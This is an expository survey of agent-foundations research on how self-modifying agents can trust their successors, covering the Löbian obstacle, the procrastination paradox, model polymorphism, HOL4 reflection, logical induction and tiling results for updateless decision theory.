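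Discounting is one way to make a utility function continuous, so that events far enough in the future can change the total only slightly. The button agent's original utility function is not continuous. If the agent presses the button after a million steps, that future is identical for the first million steps to one in which it never presses, yet their utilities differ by 1. According to this objection, the paradox is a fault in the chosen goal, and many otherwise good methods of reasoning fail on infinite problems like this one.

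By one reader's account, the 2015 report answers by appealing to how people reason. Anyone who considers the button problem can see that the only way to get the button pressed is to do it now, even if time never ends. A formal theory that misses this fails to capture part of human reasoning, which we should want to capture before we rely on an AI system's reasoning. People presumably notice that all the steps are alike, so a reason to wait now is a reason to wait always. The agent's proof never uses this fact. The report's argument is a good reason to look for a better theory of self-trust, but little reason to expect a real system with a deadline to procrastinate forever.

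Requiring continuity also restricts which values an agent can have. It implies that if a flourishing civilization lasted long enough before ending, the result would be almost as good as if it had lasted forever. Someone who rejects this has a discontinuous utility function, and an AI system meant to serve that person's values could not assume continuity.

The objection holds even without full continuity, however. The paradox depends on a goal whose failure never becomes definite. If the goal is instead that no command to the grid ever exceeds a safe voltage, the system can fail only through a particular command, and in a computable environment a theory can prove that failure by calculation. A theory that also proved that no command would ever exceed the limit would contradict itself. So if a consistent theory proves that the system will meet this goal, the system will meet it.

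This does not hold for the goal that the agent eventually presses the button, because no finite amount of waiting can show that the press will never come. A consistent but unsound theory can prove that a press will come when none ever does, much as PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1. For such goals, an agent needs its successor's theory to be sound, not just consistent. The objection is right that the paradox concerns a limited class of goals, and adding a deadline removes a goal from that class, but the class still includes ordinary goals such as eventually repairing a fault or answering a request.

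None of these changes to the goal removes the Löbian obstacle, because the substitution of 0 = 1 doesn't involve utility. If the discounting agent still fully trusts its own theory, then by Löb's theorem the theory proves that waiting is at least as good as pressing, even though waiting is worth at most 0.9. The suggester could offer that proof, and the agent would wait. Discounting can help only an agent that trusts its successor in some weaker, consistent way.

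## Partial solutions and the problems left open

Löb's theorem prevents an agent from fully trusting a successor that uses the same theory. The agent can still trust a successor whose theory is weaker than its own, or trust a successor only about certain kinds of statement.

### A chain of weaker theories

The simplest solution comes from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. They start with ZFC as T₀ and form each theory Tₙ₊₁ by adding to Tₙ the uniform reflection schema for Tₙ. For example, T₇ proves that whatever T₆ proves is true. If the program running the power grid checks proofs in T₇ and its successor will check them in T₆, the program has the reflection principle it needs and can approve the successor.

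Fallenstein and Soares note that all these theories are consistent if there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large that it cannot be reached from smaller sets by taking power sets or by combining fewer than that many of them. Logicians usually make the same assumption to show that ZFC is consistent.

However, each version must use a lower theory than the last. After seven rewrites, the program uses ZFC and cannot justify another rewrite this way. Even a program that otherwise stays the same must move down one theory at each step. Each version can also prove less than its parent, although the rewrites were meant to make the program smarter.

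An agent that starts with a stronger theory can rewrite itself more times, but still only finitely many. Logicians can combine all the theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on into a single theory, T_ω. An agent that uses T_ω can trust a first successor that uses any Tₙ, so the number of rewrites has no limit fixed in advance. But once the agent has chosen n, only n further rewrites remain. Higher infinite levels have the same problem, because every descending sequence of such levels is finite.

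The limit does prevent endless procrastination. An agent that starts at T₇ can put off pressing its button at most seven times before it reaches ZFC and must press.

### An endless chain with narrower trust

In 2013 Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each theory Tₙ trusts the next, Tₙ₊₁, but none trusts itself. An agent using one of these theories can therefore approve a successor that uses the next, which can approve its own successor, and so on without end.

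The trust covers only statements of the form "for all ℓ, ψ(k, ℓ)", where a computer can decide whether ψ holds for any given k and ℓ. In a computable environment, "for all ℓ, no command in the first ℓ steps exceeds the safe voltage" has this form. "The button eventually gets pressed" does not, because it says the button gets pressed at some step but sets no limit on which one. So the agent cannot use this kind of trust to justify waiting in the button problem.

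A comparison of expected utilities also seems to have the wrong form, because it involves infinite sums. Fallenstein and Soares show how to rewrite it when the agent discounts the future. Let u(a, t) be the expected utility, between 0 and 1, that the agent receives at step t if it now takes action a. Let γₜ be the weight of step t, where all the weights have a finite sum. To take a instead of the fallback action f, the agent needs a proof that

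Σ γₜ · u(a, t) ≥ Σ γₜ · u(f, t).

This is equivalent to the claim that, for all r and s,

Σ_{t≤r} γₜ · u(a, t) + Σ_{t>r} γₜ ≥ Σ_{t≤s} γₜ · u(f, t).

The left side is the utility of a with every step after r set to the maximum of 1. The right side is the utility of f with every step after s set to 0. If a is at least as good as f, its best case is never below f's worst case. Conversely, the contributions of these later steps shrink to zero as r and s grow, so if the inequality holds for every r and s, a is at least as good as f. The infinite sum on the left equals the total weight minus the weights up to step r, so a computer can check the inequality for any particular r and s if all the numbers are rational and computable.

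Suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the old grid routine earns 0.4 at every step, and a proposed change would earn 0.3. After four steps, the change has earned 0.3 × 15/16, or about 0.28. It can gain at most another 1/16, for a total of about 0.34, but the old routine has already earned 0.375. This short calculation refutes the claim that the change is at least as good. If the successor's theory proved that claim, the theory would contradict itself.

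When the comparison takes this form, an agent using Tₙ can show that whatever its successor proves about the comparison in Tₙ₊₁ is true. The agent needs a discounted goal to do this, and every version must still adopt a new theory, even if nothing else about it changes.

### Model polymorphism

Model polymorphism, described in section 6.3 of MIRI's 2015 report, lets successive versions of an agent keep the same theory and the same rule for accepting updates. Later that year, in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar applied it to an operating system that can replace itself but must stay safe, for example by never overwriting a certain file.

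The problem is easier when the system accepts only updates that come with a proof of safety and leave the replacement mechanism, including the proof checker, unchanged. People then have to establish only once that the checker's logic is trustworthy, and they can do this from outside the system. The same argument would be enough for the proof-carrying modifications that Amin proposes in light of progress in verification and large language models, as long as they could never change the checker. The problem is harder when updates may change the replacement mechanism itself, because each version then has to trust proofs about versions that will make their own rules.

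Model polymorphism handles this with a parameter t, which ranges over the whole numbers. Let S(t, v) mean that system v, together with any updated versions it permits, behaves safely for t updates. Let L(t) mean that there are t strongly inaccessible cardinals, one above another. The system installs an update v only if it has a proof that

for all t, L(t) → S(t, v).

The initial system, v₀, can then justify its own rule as follows.

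1. Its designers have checked that v₀ is safe before it installs anything, which is S(0, v₀).
2. If v₀ installs v, there is a proof that L(t) implies S(t, v) for every t.
3. Suppose L(t + 1) is true. The largest of the t + 1 cardinals provides a model of the theory, which is a collection of sets in which all the axioms hold. The other t cardinals are inside it, so L(t) is true in the model.
4. Everything the theory proves is true in the model, so S(t, v) is true there. If S(t, v) means the same inside the model as outside, v really is safe for t updates.
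5. Installing v used one update, so v₀ is safe for t + 1 updates. Together with step 1, this shows that L(t) implies S(t, v₀) for every t.

Step 5 ends with the same statement about v₀ that v₀ requires for its updates, so the same argument can justify the rule in any update that keeps it. Each act of trust uses up one cardinal but leaves one fewer update to cover, so the losses cancel. The proof covers every value of t, so nobody has to choose a starting level such as 7, and no version reaches the bottom level.

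Each of these systems proves only that it is safe for t updates if t nested inaccessible cardinals exist, and its builders have to accept that they exist for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that this follows from ZFC plus the much stronger assumption that there is a Mahlo cardinal, which is an inaccessible cardinal with as many inaccessibles below it as its own size. Set theorists use this assumption, but ZFC cannot prove it, so accepting it is an extra commitment.

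### Testing the method in a theorem prover

Fallenstein and Kumar implemented the reflection principle behind steps 3 and 4 in HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic (HOL). Kumar and other researchers had already described HOL within HOL4 and proved that every theorem of this "inner" HOL is true in all its models. Fallenstein and Kumar still had to build a suitable model and show that statements have the same meaning inside and outside it. They wrote about 1,800 lines of code to do this automatically, supported by about 1,000 lines of proof script.

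The first result in "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" assumes one inaccessible cardinal and shows that if inner HOL proves a given statement, the statement is true. This is not enough for a chain of updates, because proofs in inner HOL cannot use the same assumption about the cardinal. The second result adds the parameter t and gives the repeatable principle that model polymorphism needs. The paper leaves building an actual self-modifying system to future work.

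According to MIRI, Fallenstein worried that theory alone would give researchers a poor sense of where the engineering difficulties lie. The project supported this concern, since its most important unexpected difficulty came from HOL's polymorphism, which lets one definition apply to many types of object. For example, a statement cannot mention the type that contains the model, because the method would then require that type to be smaller than itself.

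An existing theorem prover, Milawa, could already replace its whole proof checker, but only with one that accepts only statements the old checker could have proved. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest that their approach could instead require a proof that the new checker accepts only true statements. A successor could then prove things its parent could not, which would make it smarter in a more interesting way than just being faster.

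MIRI announced that the pair next aimed to build toy agents inside HOL that reason by model polymorphism. In *Formal Methods and Artificial Intelligence*, Kumar (2017) still thought it was too early for most proofs about AI because nobody knew exactly what to prove. He presented reasoning about more powerful agents as the one area where formal methods could already help.

### Harder tests of self-trust

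In the research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein pose two open problems about Vingean reflection and refer readers to the 2015 report for both. The first is how agents can reason reliably about smarter agents without violating the Vingean principle. The second is how agents can become very confident in agents that reason as they do without running into paradoxes. Model polymorphism partly answers the second, for agents that reason by proof and have a suitable safety goal.

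Model polymorphism and a design called the Consistency Waterfall already avoided both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. Researchers were still dissatisfied with them but had not explained clearly what was missing, so *Vingean Reflection Open Problems*, posted after a MIRI workshop in the summer of 2015, describes harder tests.

In the imitation problem, an agent faces a decision that would take a lot of computation. It sees a copy of itself in the same situation take action a, and it can prove that the copy takes only actions it has proved safe. Copying that action would save the computation, but an agent that uses model polymorphism cannot justify doing so. Trusting the copy's proof uses up one cardinal, as in step 3 above. That is acceptable for a future decision, because the agent will then have one fewer update to cover. Here the agent faces the same decision as the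 copy and has just as many updates to cover, so it cannot do with one fewer cardinal.

A commenter objected that an agent should not pass this test. Suppose a perfect predictor tells the agent that it is about to take action a. The agent reasons that it takes only safe actions, so a must be safe, and takes it. But a could be any action, and nobody has checked it. The commenter wanted a guarantee that, for every decision, some version of the agent has verified the action. The post's author replied by adding a condition that the agent must know that the copy decided for itself, or that the chain of imitation ends in a copy that did. This removes the circular case and leaves a reasonable request, since people often rely on a calculation that a competent colleague has done.

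The notebook problem is about trusting a past self. An agent proves a difficult statement X and, because it is short of memory, writes X in a notebook. A week later it reads the note and concludes that it must have proved X, that is, □X. By Löb's theorem, it cannot have a general rule for inferring X from □X, so it may have to find the proof again.

The mathematician Nik Weaver proposed that the agent treat □X, □□X and so on as permission for any action that X would permit. The agent can then act on □X without inferring X. Weaver considers this rule only a first step in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013). Suppose the agent proves "X or □X". Either half would permit the action, but the agent has proved neither separately, so the rule does not apply. Ignoring every mention of provability would go too far. PA proves that if it proves its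 own consistency, it is inconsistent. Without the provability symbols, this becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

Weaver's fuller solution adds the notion "assertible", which roughly means that a statement has a perfect justification. The system can infer "X is assertible" from X, but has no general principle for the reverse inference. It can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. It can therefore conclude from "X or □X" that X is assertible, since each alternative implies it. Weaver also proves that if the underlying theory of arithmetic is sound, the system never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible. An agent could then safely act on arithmetical statements it has proved assertible.

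The simpler rule does not solve the imitation problem. A copy that follows it might have acted on X, □X, □□X or a longer version, and an observer can prove only that the copy used some number of boxes. To act, the observer would need to know how many. According to the post, a clever fix for this problem might exist. The rule also leaves the original Löbian obstacle in place.

Another test is whether an agent can accept itself as it is. Most logical agents with a strict safety requirement would want to destroy themselves, because they cannot prove that they will be safe in the future. The waterfall designs avoid this by letting the agent turn itself into a slightly different "child", but such an agent has to rewrite itself every time it examines its own code. Model polymorphism lets an agent stay unchanged. Yudkowsky argued that even this fails the test in spirit, because the agent trusts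 its later self only because it is later, so the passage of time takes the place of the modification the agent would otherwise have to make. The post's author did not know how to state a stronger test that captures this concern.

### Probability and decision theory

The workshop also left open how to extend these results to agents that use probabilities and face more complicated decisions. Researchers did not know, for example, whether Christiano's probabilistic system escaped the Löbian obstacle. Stuart Armstrong had observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but, as Demski and colleagues note, he did not prove that a probabilistic agent would trust its successors.

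In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them with further computation. One of their theorems gives a form of self-trust. Roughly, if the reasoner supposes that its later self will give a statement a probability above p, its own probability for the statement is at least about p. This is progress on the probabilistic problem, but the theorem covers only beliefs, and an agent also needs to trust its later choices. In 2019 Demski and Garrabrant judged that the positive results about agents still covered only limited kinds of agent, such as satisficers, which aim for a fixed threshold of success. Later attempts include the post "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard", in LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*.

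This kind of stability is usually called tiling. An agent's properties tile if the agent has no motive to change them. In 2025 Demski and colleagues sketched proofs of tiling for two versions of updateless decision theory. One of them, UDT 1.1, chooses a complete plan for all situations at once. If utility depends only on the agent's outward behavior, then for any plan that includes a self-modification, another plan produces the same behavior without it and has the same expected utility. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself. But it has worked out all its later actions in advance, so the result does not satisfy the Vingean principle.

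UDT 1.0 chooses only its response to the present situation, which leaves later choices open but can keep the agent stuck with a worse outcome. Suppose it chooses between a red and a green button on two occasions. It receives $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the chance that it chooses red on the other occasion is above two-thirds, it will choose red now, even though choosing green both times would pay more. An agent in this position has a reason to rewrite itself, so any tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 has to exclude such cases.

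The main theorem shows that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself, even if it knows only that its later actions will follow its decision rule. This addresses the workshop's question about whether an agent can leave itself unchanged, for an agent that maximizes expected utility. The theorem relies on strong assumptions. Each modification can change the response to only one observation. The agent must also value its later choice at least as highly as if it already knew the best action, which is like a chess player knowing how good a move will be before finding it. Demski and colleagues concede that this almost violates the Vingean principle.

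One hope is to weaken the assumptions by building on logical induction, but a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost arbitrary, and updateless decision theory relies on early beliefs. Demski and Martín Soto specified a combination of the two in 2023 but did not obtain a tiling theorem. The 2025 paper proposes further conditions on the agent's probabilities and conjectures that some version of them will allow a more realistic result.
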